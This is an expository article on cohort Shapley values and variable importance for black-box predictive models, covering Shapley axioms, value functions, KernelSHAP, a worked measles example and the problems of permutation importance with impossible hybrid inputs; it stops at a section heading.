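# Cohort Shapley values and the measurement of variable importance in black-box models

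## What it means for an input to matter to a prediction

In statistics and machine learning, variable importance concerns how much each input to a predictive model contributes to its predictions. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to score loan applicants, patients and defendants, and a person with a bad score usually wants to know which facts about them produced it. Most methods alter some of the inputs and recompute the score. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) introduced a different method, cohort Shapley, which compares the person with groups of real people who resemble them on some of the inputs, so it never needs a score for an invented person.

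A bank refuses a loan because a model's score for the applicant fell below the bank's cut-off. The model computed the score from the applicant's income, debts, age and years in work. Which of these four inputs explains the refusal?

Each input to a model is a variable, often called a feature or predictor in the literature. One row of the data, such as one applicant, is an observation, and the observation whose prediction needs explaining is the target. A model is a black box when people can see its outputs but cannot read its workings, or find them too complex to follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example, along with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. These models are often the most accurate available, but accuracy is not always enough. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that someone who understands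 how a prediction works might gain a scientific insight from it, or spot a flaw that will make the model fail on new data. They might also find that the model treats some people unfairly.

There are *n* observations and *d* variables. Observation *i* is the list **x**ᵢ = (xᵢ₁, …, xᵢ_d), the model is a function *f*, and the number to explain is *f*(**x**ₜ), the prediction for target *t*. A variable's local importance is its importance for that one prediction, and its global importance is its importance over a whole data set. The two can differ a lot. If few applicants have ever gone bankrupt, a past bankruptcy will have little global importance in a lending model, but it may account for the entire refusal of one of those few. In *Quasi-regression with shrinkage*, Jiang and Owen (2003) report a typical global result, that one variable acting alone accounted for more than half of the variance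 in a black-box function from machine learning, which would be of little use to someone asking about their own score.

### Three senses of "important"

Mase and colleagues also credit Jiang and Owen with distinguishing three senses of "important". A variable is causally important if changing it would change the actual outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. It is important to the prediction if changing it would change the model's output, and important to accuracy if the model would predict worse without it.

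Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a medical case in which these senses differ. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them, a rule-based learner, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because an existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. So asthma was important to the prediction and lowered the predicted risk. Its causal effect may well be the opposite, since asthmatics without that care could be at much higher risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could seriously harm patients.

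A variable can also be important to a model's prediction without being important to its accuracy. Suppose a lender records both annual income and monthly pay, and the fitted model uses only annual income. Changing annual income changes the score a lot. But if the lender deletes it and refits the model, the new model gets nearly the same information from monthly pay, and accuracy hardly drops.

For the refused applicant, the relevant kind of importance is importance to the prediction. Mase and colleagues argued in 2019 that an explanation should use the model the bank deployed, because a refitted model did not make the decision. They also set causality aside. Ideally the variables that predict repayment would also have driven the decision, but they may not have. If a model puts heavy weight on a variable with no causal effect, the applicant and the bank both have reason to want to know. Cohort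 Shapley and its main rivals all try to measure importance in this sense. The sense is a modest one. Owen (2022) remarks in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, a set of conference slides, that importance here is "transferred not created". Income matters because the score matters, and the method assumes that the score matters.

Under some conditions, a variable's importance to the prediction does carry causal information. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output as an analyst sets one variable to each of its values in turn and leaves the others as recorded. Its formula is identical to one that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causality, derived for estimating causal effects from observational data. The plot therefore estimates a causal effect if the model predicts well, the plotted variable affects none of the others,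 and those others account for every common cause of the plotted variable and the outcome. These are strong requirements. In Zhao and Hastie's example, Boston house prices seemed insensitive to nitrogen oxide pollution until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then dropped. They left open whether pollution caused the drop.

### Causes of effects

Being able to rerun a model does not make it easy to measure how much an input matters, according to Owen's slides. An analyst can enter a higher income and see how the score changes, while researchers who study patients or economies cannot test a change so easily. Owen presents the argument from this advantage under the heading "Easy!" and follows it with "Actually no".

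Rerunning the model with a changed input shows what the change would do, which answers a question about the effects of a cause. The applicant has been refused and asks what led to the refusal, which is a question about the causes of an effect. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843 and judged the effects of causes to be "far more accessible to our study". According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), his warning has largely gone unheeded. One exception was the statistician Paul Holland, who held in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that statistical analysis is better suited to the effects of causes than to the causes of effects.

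*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Before one woman, Juanita, takes the drug, she can decide whether to take it by comparing her forecast risk of diabetes with and without it. Now suppose she has taken 80 mg a day for three years and has diabetes, and the question is whether the drug caused it. Both facts are known, so there is no further event to forecast. Courts sometimes apply a "but for" test, under which the drug caused her diabetes if she would have stayed healthy without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had not taken it.

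Even excellent data may give only a range for the probability that a drug caused a particular person's illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a large randomised trial on people just like Juanita, 30% of those who took the drug developed diabetes, as did 10% of those who did not. Dawid and Musio's lower bound for the probability that the drug caused her diabetes is one minus the ratio of the smaller risk to the larger, which here is 1 − 10/30, or two thirds. The upper bound is 1. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, though data on further variables might.

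A black box removes that difficulty, because we can run the model again for the same applicant with a higher income. It is still difficult to deal with several causes at once. Dawid and Musio consider only a single suspected cause, and they judge that general understanding of cases with multiple competing causes has "not reached maturity". Mase and colleagues observe in their 2023 article that a model with many inputs is always such a case.

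Their election example shows that a "but for" test can identify several causes or none. Suppose a candidate loses by 10,000 votes, and one issue produced a swing of 11,000 votes against her. She would have won but for that issue, so it seems fair to call it the reason she lost. But if ten issues each produced a swing of more than 10,000 votes, all ten pass the test. If she loses by 15,000 votes and two issues each produced a swing of 11,000, neither passes, because removing only one of them would still have left her the loser, although removing both would have elected her. A refused loan applicant can be in either position. Perhaps a higher income or smaller debts would each have been enough to secure the loan, or perhaps only the two together. Owen's slides make the same point with the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which might not have happened but for fog, crowding, extra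 fuel, distractions or poor communications.

Testing attribution methods against each other cannot settle which attribution is right, because nobody has a record of the true answers, as there is for predictions on held-out data. The methods differ mainly because they define importance differently.

It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes of a score. The applicant's low income may be the effect of years out of work, and those years the effect of an illness. Nobody could have changed some variables, such as year of birth or ancestry, and Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation" would exclude these as causes. Bollen and Pearl objected that on this principle the moon does not cause the tides. Whoever is right, a person asking about a score may well need to know how their year of birth affected it, so an attribution method has to cover such variables.

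### Interaction, dependence and hybrid inputs

Owen lists four decisions required to measure a variable's importance: which value the variable starts from, which value it changes to, what values the other variables take during the change, and how to combine the resulting changes in the prediction.

These decisions are easiest when the model is additive, meaning that *f*(**x**) is a sum *f*₁(x₁) + … + *f*_d(x_d) with one term per variable, and the variables are independent of one another. Changing income then has the same effect whatever the debts are. An analyst still has to choose between, say, the variance of the income term and its full range, but can consider income by itself.

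Two variables interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, and their effects are then not additive. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with four probabilities of catching measles. Only one of them, 0.03, is a real estimate, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; the other three are hypothetical.

| | Not immune | Immune |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
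| Exposed | 0.90 | 0.03 |

If nearly everyone is unexposed and not immune, exposure is the more important variable, because it would raise a typical person's risk from 0 to 0.90, while immunity would change nothing. If nearly everyone is exposed and immune, immunity is more important, because losing it would raise the risk from 0.03 to 0.90, while avoiding exposure would only lower it to 0. The table of risks is the same in both populations, so the ranking depends on the population as well as the model.

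Dependence is a property of the data, not the model. Two variables are dependent when knowing one of them changes which values of the other are likely. Waist and hip size are dependent, for example, since people with large waists mostly have large hips. This makes it hard to ask what a model would predict for someone if their waist were much larger. If we enlarge the hips too, the change no longer isolates the waist, but if we leave them as they are, the prediction is for a body that hardly anyone has. Mase and colleagues consider dependence far harder to deal with than interaction, because the reasonable changes to one variable can depend on all the others and on their combinations.

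Most importance methods change some variables and hold the rest fixed, and the result is a hybrid input: an artificial input with some variables from one observation and the rest from another observation or a reference point. The notation is compact. Let *u* be a set of variables and −*u* all the others. Then **x**₋ᵤ:**z**ᵤ is the input that takes the variables in *u* from **z** and everything else from **x**. Owen's example has nine variables and *u* = {1, 3, 7, 8}, which gives

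**x**₋ᵤ:**z**ᵤ = (z₁, x₂, z₃, x₄, x₅, x₆, z₇, z₈, x₉).

The difference *f*(**x**₋ᵤ:**z**ᵤ) − *f*(**x**) is a clue to how much the variables in *u* matter together. Its size can depend on the values of the variables outside *u* if they interact with those in *u*. If the two groups of variables are dependent, the hybrid input **x**₋ᵤ:**z**ᵤ may also describe no real person. For example, combining a 24-year-old applicant's age with a 55-year-old's work record gives a 24-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

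Masayoshi Mase of Hitachi and Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler of Stanford University developed cohort Shapley to avoid such inputs, and released the first paper in November 2019. The method applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced reward, to average predictions over real observations. It reveals the target's values one at a time, without changing them, and tracks how the average prediction shifts among the observations that still resemble the target. In his slides, Owen calls this a "fourth importance", which measures how much knowing a variable tells us about the prediction. He presented the method in a Stanford seminar on 29 September 2021 titled "Variable Importance, Cohort Shapley Value, and Redlining". The announcement, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Art Owen* (2021), defines redlining as the impact of a protected variable on an algorithm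 trained without it. In two further papers, the three researchers applied the approach to fairness and to identifying which facts single a person out in a data set. Their review article, *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, appeared in the *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application* in August 2023, with funding from Hitachi and the US National Science Foundation.

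## The Shapley value and the choices it leaves open

Cohort Shapley and its main alternatives divide credit by the same rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games. In these games, several players earn a reward together, and we know what every smaller group of them could have earned without the rest. The rule sets each player's share of the reward, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes as an a priori evaluation of the player's prospects in the game.

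To explain a prediction, we let the variables be the players. A value function *v* gives every subset *u* of the *d* variables a number *v*(*u*), with *v*(∅) = 0 for the empty set. The number for the full set is the total to divide, and φⱼ is variable *j*'s share of it. When *j* joins a subset *u*, the value changes by *v*(*u* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*u*), which is the incremental value of *j*. Shapley's division follows from four axioms:

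- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, φ₁ + … + φ_d = *v*({1, …, *d*}).
- Symmetry: if two variables have the same incremental value for every subset that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable whose incremental value is always zero gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions *v* and *w*, each variable's share of the sum is the sum of its shares, φⱼ(*v* + *w*) = φⱼ(*v*) + φⱼ(*w*).

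Shapley listed only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. His efficiency axiom gave the whole reward to any group that accounts for all of it, so a dummy player outside the group gets nothing.

Only one division satisfies all four axioms:

φⱼ = Σᵤ [ |*u*|! (*d* − |*u*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*u* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*u*) ]

The sum runs over every subset *u* that does not contain *j*, and |*u*| is the number of variables in *u*. The factorials count the orders in which the variables can arrive one at a time. There are *d*! possible orders, and in |*u*|! (*d* − |*u*| − 1)! of them the variables that arrive before *j* are exactly those in *u*. So φⱼ is what *j* adds on arrival, averaged over all the orders. With three variables there are six orders. Variable 1 arrives first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after variable 2 and once after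 variable 3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

This averaging also works for the elections where the "but for" test failed. Let *v*(*u*) be 1 if removing the issues in *u* would have elected the candidate, and 0 otherwise. If she would have won only with both of two issues removed, the issue removed second gets all the credit in each order, so each issue averages one half. If removing any one of ten issues would have been enough, the issue removed first gets all the credit, so each averages one tenth.

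Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the logical expression "1 OR 1" to make a similar point about models. Earlier methods hid one input at a time. Hiding either 1 leaves the result certain to be 1, so those methods found both inputs irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also hid both inputs together. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. Learning that either input is 1 raises this chance to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. The two inputs share the increase of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8.

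### Why additivity is the debatable axiom

The axioms lead to a single division because any value function is a sum of simple ones. Each simple function belongs to one group of variables, and equals a fixed amount when the whole group is present and zero otherwise. Variables outside the group are dummies, so they get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, which by efficiency add up to the fixed amount. By additivity, a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares across all the groups. In "1 OR 1", the fixed amount is 1/4 for each input alone and −1/4 for the pair, because the inputs' joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Each input therefore gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, as before.

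Mase and colleagues find the symmetry and dummy axioms compelling. They also cite Christoph Molnar, who wrote a survey of the field and suggests that efficiency might even be required where the law entitles people to an explanation. They call additivity "more debatable" but adopt it.

Additivity links the answers for different value functions, while the other axioms concern one value function at a time. Such a link is natural for someone who plays two unrelated games and collects both payoffs, but the refused loan applicant is asking about one score from one model. Yet additivity determines how much credit she sees for each variable whenever the variables interact. Suppose variable 1 alone is worth 3 points, variable 2 alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 90. The Shapley value gives them 46.5 and 43.5. Another rule would divide the 90 points in proportion to what each variable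 achieves alone, which gives variable 1 everything. That rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom here, and fails only additivity.

The case for additivity is partly convenience, since it lets an analyst explain each tree in a random forest and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also argue that attribution forces a model into a linear form anyway, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has.

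However, dropping additivity need not change the answer. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition together lead to the Shapley value. Monotonicity requires that when a variable's incremental values are at least as large in one game as in another, its share must be at least as large too. The proportional rule also breaks this condition, since a variable's share under it depends on what the other variable achieves alone. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the original axioms need to apply only to the game in question and the games that can be built by adding and subtracting its subgames. This weakens the objection that additivity brings in unrelated games, although even these games may mean little to the applicant.

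In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought Young's condition into machine learning under the name "consistency" and claimed that it made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this claim with the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where every input is 1 for the target and almost always 0 elsewhere. If we always add the variables in the order 1, 2, 3, the third gets all the credit. This division satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions but is not the Shapley value, so symmetry is still needed.

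A broader objection is that the axioms may suit games better than explanations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the axioms introduce properties people may not expect of an explanation, and recommends Shapley values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Judging whether the interpretation is clear requires knowing what *v* measures, which the axioms do not specify.

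### Three value functions

Mase and colleagues accept that the axioms have "considerable logical force, conditional on the value function being a reasonable one". Sundararajan and Najmi go further, arguing that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The axioms do determine how to divide any given *v*, so this claim is too strong if it means they achieve nothing. But two analysts using different value functions can follow the axioms exactly and give the same applicant different explanations.

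The Shapley value is difficult to apply to models because a player can be left out of a game, but most models need an input for every variable. To find the value of knowing only an applicant's income and age, an analyst must decide what to do about debts and years in work. Some early methods retrained the model without the absent variables. Methods that keep the deployed model mostly use one of three value functions.

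Baseline Shapley fills the gaps from one fixed reference point **z**, such as a typical applicant:

*v*(*u*) = *f*(**x**ₜ,ᵤ:**z**₋ᵤ) − *f*(**z**)

As *u* grows, the hybrid input changes from the reference point **z** to the target **x**ₜ one variable at a time, and the Shapley value divides the total difference *f*(**x**ₜ) − *f*(**z**) among the variables.

Marginal Shapley draws the absent variables at random, without regard to the known ones, and averages the predictions:

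*v*(*u*) = E[*f*(**x**ₜ,ᵤ:**Z**₋ᵤ)] − E[*f*(**Z**)]

Here **Z** is a random input and E denotes an average over its possible values. This version is also called interventional. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave equal weight to every combination of possible values, however rare. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, drew each variable separately according to how often its values occur in the data. A third option is to draw whole observations and copy the absent variables from them. Sundararajan and Najmi call this random baseline Shapley.

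Drawing whole observations and drawing each variable separately can give different answers. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, two variables are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half, and the model multiplies them. Both variables are 1 for the target, so its prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.5 over whole observations, but if we draw the variables separately, both are 1 only a quarter of the time and the average is 0.25. The two variables split the difference between the target's prediction and the average equally, so each gets 0.25 with whole observations and 0.375 with separate draws.

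Conditional Shapley averages over the inputs that are likely, given the known variables:

*v*(*u*) = E[*f*(**X**) | **X**ᵤ = **x**ₜ,ᵤ] − E[*f*(**X**)]

where **X** follows the distribution of the data. If we know only that an applicant is 24, marginal Shapley draws the work record from applicants of every age, and conditional Shapley draws it from 24-year-olds. When the variables are independent, the two versions coincide, because age then carries no information about work record. Cohort Shapley belongs to the conditional family.

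All three value functions appear in Lundberg and Lee's article. They define their measure, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), by the conditional average. To simplify computation, they then suggest assuming that the variables are independent, which gives the marginal version. If the model is also linear, they replace the absent variables with their means, which gives baseline Shapley with the average input as the reference point. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "SHAP values" alone which value function an analyst used. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, note that most software uses the marginal version, probably because the conditional one requires a model of how the variables depend on each other.

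### Axioms for the game and axioms for the model

Shapley's axioms concern the value function *v*, but a person reading an explanation cares about the model *f*, and an attribution can satisfy the axioms for *v* without having the corresponding properties for *f*. Sundararajan and Najmi restated the axioms for the model. Their dummy axiom, for example, requires zero attribution for a variable that the model ignores. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because changing an ignored variable never changes the prediction.

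Conditional Shapley can give credit to a variable that the model never uses. In one example, the model is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *y*², and the target has the very rare combination *x* = 5 and *y* = 5. Everyone else has *x* = 1, and *y* is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average prediction is about 2.5. Only the target has *x* = 5, so learning *x* identifies the target and raises the average from 2.5 to 25, exactly as learning *y* does. Each variable therefore gets 11.25. The model ignores *x*, but *x* is not a dummy in the game because learning it changes the average prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect, and for some audits it is the main reason to use the method.

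Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional Shapley violates linearity, their version of additivity for models, but it is linear in the model when the list of variables is fixed. They add a second model, *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*, and find that *y* gets 13.25 in the combined model, where they expected 22.5 + 0. They got the 22.5 by treating *y*² as a function of *y* alone, with no other variable in the game. If both variables take part throughout, *y* gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

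Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline Shapley, and they prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms about *f*. Besides dummy, symmetry and linearity, the list requires that changing a variable's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the attributions. It also requires that if the model's output never falls as a variable rises, raising that variable in the target never lowers its attribution. If we replace this last axiom with one about proportionality, the only method left is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference point to the target. For the model (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, with a target of (5, 1) and a reference point of (0, 0), baseline Shapley gives the variables 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Both theorems take the reference point as given, so neither helps an analyst choose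 it.

### What KernelSHAP computes

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same article, estimates Shapley values for any model. Olsen and Jullum consider it the state of the art for tabular data. It works with whichever value function the analyst supplies, usually the marginal one.

The program picks a number of subsets *u* and computes *v*(*u*) for each. It then looks for shares φ₁, …, φ_d such that the shares of the variables in *u* add up to something close to *v*(*u*), for all the chosen subsets at once. This is a linear regression on columns of ones and zeros that record which variables are present. Each subset's squared error has the weight

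(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*u*|) × |*u*| × (*d* − |*u*|) ]

where C(*d*, |*u*|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four variables, subsets of one or three variables have weight 1/4 and subsets of two have weight 1/8. The formula makes the weight of the full set infinite, which forces the shares to add up to the total, as efficiency requires.

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all 2^*d* subsets returns the Shapley values exactly. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of them and its answers are approximate. Olsen and Jullum found that replacing some of the randomness in the weights with fixed values cut the number of subsets needed for a given accuracy by 5% to 50%.

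The "kernel" in KernelSHAP is this set of weights on subsets. The regression approximates *v* as a function of which variables are present, and the predictions come from the original model. In the 2020 version of their first paper, Mase and colleagues instead describe KernelSHAP as computing baseline Shapley for a kernel regression approximation to *f*, a smoothed substitute for the model. Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not support that description.

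KernelSHAP also accepts several reference points and averages over them. Mase and colleagues consider it very reasonable to use every training observation, and call the result all baseline Shapley. Its value function is

*v*(*u*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ *f*(**x**ₜ,ᵤ:**x**ᵢ,₋ᵤ) − *f*(**x**ᵢ) ]

This is the marginal version that copies the values of absent variables from whole observations. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging the value functions and dividing the result among the variables gives the same shares as computing baseline Shapley once for each observation and averaging. Analysts who use this method don't have to choose one reference person, but they are still choosing the whole data set as a reference.

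### The measles example, worked through

The earlier measles table shows how much the reference matters. Exposed people have a risk of 0.90 without immunity and 0.03 with it, and unexposed people have no risk. The target is exposed and not immune. How much of the target's 0.90 risk is due to exposure, and how much to the lack of immunity?

Take an unexposed, immune person as the baseline, whose risk is 0. If we change exposure first, the risk rises to 0.03, and removing immunity then raises it by a further 0.87. If we remove immunity first, the risk stays at 0, and exposure then adds the whole 0.90. Averaging over the two orders gives

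exposure: (0.03 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.465
lack of immunity: (0.87 + 0) / 2 = 0.435

These are the 46.5 and 43.5 points of the earlier example, so the proportional rule would have given exposure all 0.90.

If the baseline is instead an unexposed person who is not immune, the risk is again 0. The baseline and the target agree on immunity, so changing it has no effect in either order. Exposure gets 0.90 and lack of immunity gets 0. If the baseline is an exposed, immune person, the risk is 0.03, so exposure gets 0 and lack of immunity gets the whole difference of 0.87.

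With a population as the reference, we need to know how common each kind of person is. Suppose half the people are exposed, 90% are immune, and the two are independent. The marginal and conditional versions then agree, and we need four averages:

- Nothing known: 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.90) = 0.0585
- Exposure known: 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.117
- Lack of immunity known: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45
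- Both known: 0.90

Exposure adds 0.117 − 0.0585 = 0.0585 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 if it comes second, for an average of about 0.254. Lack of immunity adds 0.45 − 0.0585 = 0.3915 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.117 = 0.783 if it comes second, for an average of about 0.587.

| Reference | Total to divide | Exposure | Lack of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed, immune person | 0.90 | 0.465 | 0.435 |
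| Unexposed, non-immune person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Exposed, immune person | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Whole population | 0.8415 | 0.254 | 0.587 |

The last row is also the population average of baseline Shapley. The three people in the table represent 45%, 5% and 45% of the population, and the remaining 5% are identical to the target and contribute nothing. For exposure, the average is 0.45 × 0.465 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.254.

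The model, the target and the axioms are the same in every row, but changing the reference moves the attribution from "all exposure" to "all lack of immunity". Each reference corresponds to a different question, such as why this person's risk is higher than that of a vaccinated person who stayed at home, or why it is higher than average, so an explanation is incomplete without its reference.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. A refused applicant may want to hear only about things they can change, and if the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit. But a lender could use the same method to keep any variable out of the explanation, just as the unexposed, non-immune baseline removes immunity.

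Averaging over the population avoids that choice, but when the variables are dependent it brings back the choice between the marginal and conditional versions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the people are still exposed and 90% are still immune, but people without immunity mostly avoid outbreaks and only one in ten of them is exposed. Then 1% of the population is exposed and not immune, 49% is exposed and immune, and the average risk is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.49 × 0.03 = 0.0237. Both versions therefore divide 0.90 − 0.0237 = 0.8763 between exposure and immunity.

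In the marginal version, the average is 0.117 when we know only exposure and 0.45 when we know only lack of immunity, as before, so exposure gets about 0.272 and lack of immunity 0.605. In the conditional version, the average over exposed people is 0.0237 / 0.5 = 0.0474 and the average over non-immune people is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, so exposure gets about 0.417 and lack of immunity 0.459. The versions differ mainly because the marginal one averages as if half of all non-immune people were exposed, when only a tenth of them are in this population.

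## Inputs that could not occur

In the measles example, every combination of exposure and immunity describes some real people, even if only a few. In most data sets, however, some possible combinations of values describe nobody, so a hybrid input may represent someone who is very unlikely to exist or who cannot exist.

The Boston housing data from 1978, which researchers often use to test methods, contain a mild case. They describe 506 neighbourhoods by 13 variables, including the crime rate and the proportion of housing lots zoned for more than 25,000 square feet. Mase and colleagues point out that either variable can be large, but no neighbourhood has large values of both. If we shuffle the crime rates among the neighbourhoods and leave the lot sizes in place, we get some neighbourhoods with many large lots and a high crime rate, a combination that is possible but does not appear in the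 data.

Other hybrid inputs are physically impossible. Systolic blood pressure is the peak pressure as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure is the lowest pressure between beats, so diastolic pressure cannot be higher than systolic. If one patient has a systolic pressure of 95 and another has a reading of 160 over 100, combining the first patient's systolic pressure with the second's diastolic pressure gives 95 over 100. Changing a house's latitude but not its longitude may also put it in a lake.

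Some hybrids are logically impossible. Mase and colleagues mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. If a hospital records each patient's minimum, average and maximum blood oxygen, combining values from two patients can put the average below the minimum. A hybrid can also have no children and a first child who is a boy. The average observation, a common reference point for baseline Shapley, may be impossible before any mixing, because the average Titanic passenger, for example, is partly male and partly female.

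### Predictions where there are no data

A model will usually return a number for any of these inputs, with no warning that the training data had almost no influence on it. A learning method chooses *f* by comparing predictions with the outcomes in the training rows, and there are no such rows for inputs like these.

Suppose two variables are equal in every training row. The functions *x*₁ and *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) then make identical predictions on the training data, but for the hybrid input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 11. Learning methods usually include some regularization to discourage needlessly erratic functions, but Mase and colleagues argue that it cannot have worked properly in regions with few or no training inputs. Predictions there are extrapolations and depend heavily on the learning method.

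Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, used a small simulation to examine how a model predicts where it has no data. (A later version, written with Zhou, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) They generated 200 points with two variables between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so most points lay near the diagonal of a square. The outcome was *x*₁ plus a little noise, and *x*₂ had no effect. They trained a random forest on the points and repeated the exercise 100 times. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on *x*₁, as they should, but in the two empty corners of the square they also changed with *x*₂.

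A tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers the empty corner, where *x*₁ is high and *x*₂ is low, must extend far enough to contain some data. In some trees it extends to points where both variables are high, and in others to points where both are low. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner is too low, and *x*₂ appears to matter.

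Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. An explanation that uses such predictions may therefore reflect the randomness of a single training run. Mase and colleagues warn that a fairness audit based on artificial inputs can also misrepresent how a model treats real people.

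### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, together with random forests. It measures a variable's global importance to accuracy, and it does so without refitting the model:

1. Compute the model's error on the data.
2. Shuffle the values of variable *j* at random among the rows, and leave every other variable in place.
3. Compute the model's error again, using the altered rows and the original outcomes.
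4. Take the increase in error as the importance of variable *j*.

In symbols, if **x̃**ᵢ is row *i* after the shuffle and *L* is a measure of error such as the squared difference,

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ *L*(yᵢ, *f*(**x̃**ᵢ)) − *L*(yᵢ, *f*(**x**ᵢ)) ]

Breiman tested each tree only on its "out-of-bag" rows, the rows it had not trained on. Later users apply the method to any kind of model.

Step 2 creates impossible inputs because every shuffled row combines two observations, and step 3 uses the model's predictions for these rows to compute a score. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Partial dependence plots have the same fault. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP.

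To measure the damage, Hooker and Mentch needed a case where the right ranking was known. They generated ten variables, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome

*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + 0*x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇ + 0.8*x*₈ + 1.2*x*₉ + 1.5*x*₁₀ + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All ten variables were independent except *x*₁ and *x*₂. For those two they used a Gaussian copula, a recipe that makes variables dependent without changing the distribution of either one, and set its correlation to 0 or 0.9. They fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear regression to 2,000 observations. They then ranked the variables by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations, though a caption in the article gives the number as 10.

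With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the variables correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still did, but the forests and the networks ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger one.

A linear regression is safe here because the truth is also linear, so it extrapolates correctly. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a least-squares fit the expected importance, under squared error, is

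2*β*ⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where *β*ⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ is the variable's mean. The correlations between variables do not appear in this formula. It takes a flexible model and dependent variables together to produce the error, which is a common pairing in practice.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of *x*₁ and *x*₂ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. They tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation made the two variables look more important than *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅. Larger samples removed this effect when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, larger samples lowered the two variables' average rank, but never below 5.

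Extrapolation is only part of the explanation. It explains why importance shifts from a relevant variable to an irrelevant one, but in the ten-variable simulation both correlated variables gained importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest that because *x*₁ and *x*₂ rise and fall together, their joint signal is stronger, so the trees split on one or the other more often.

### Repairs to the shuffle

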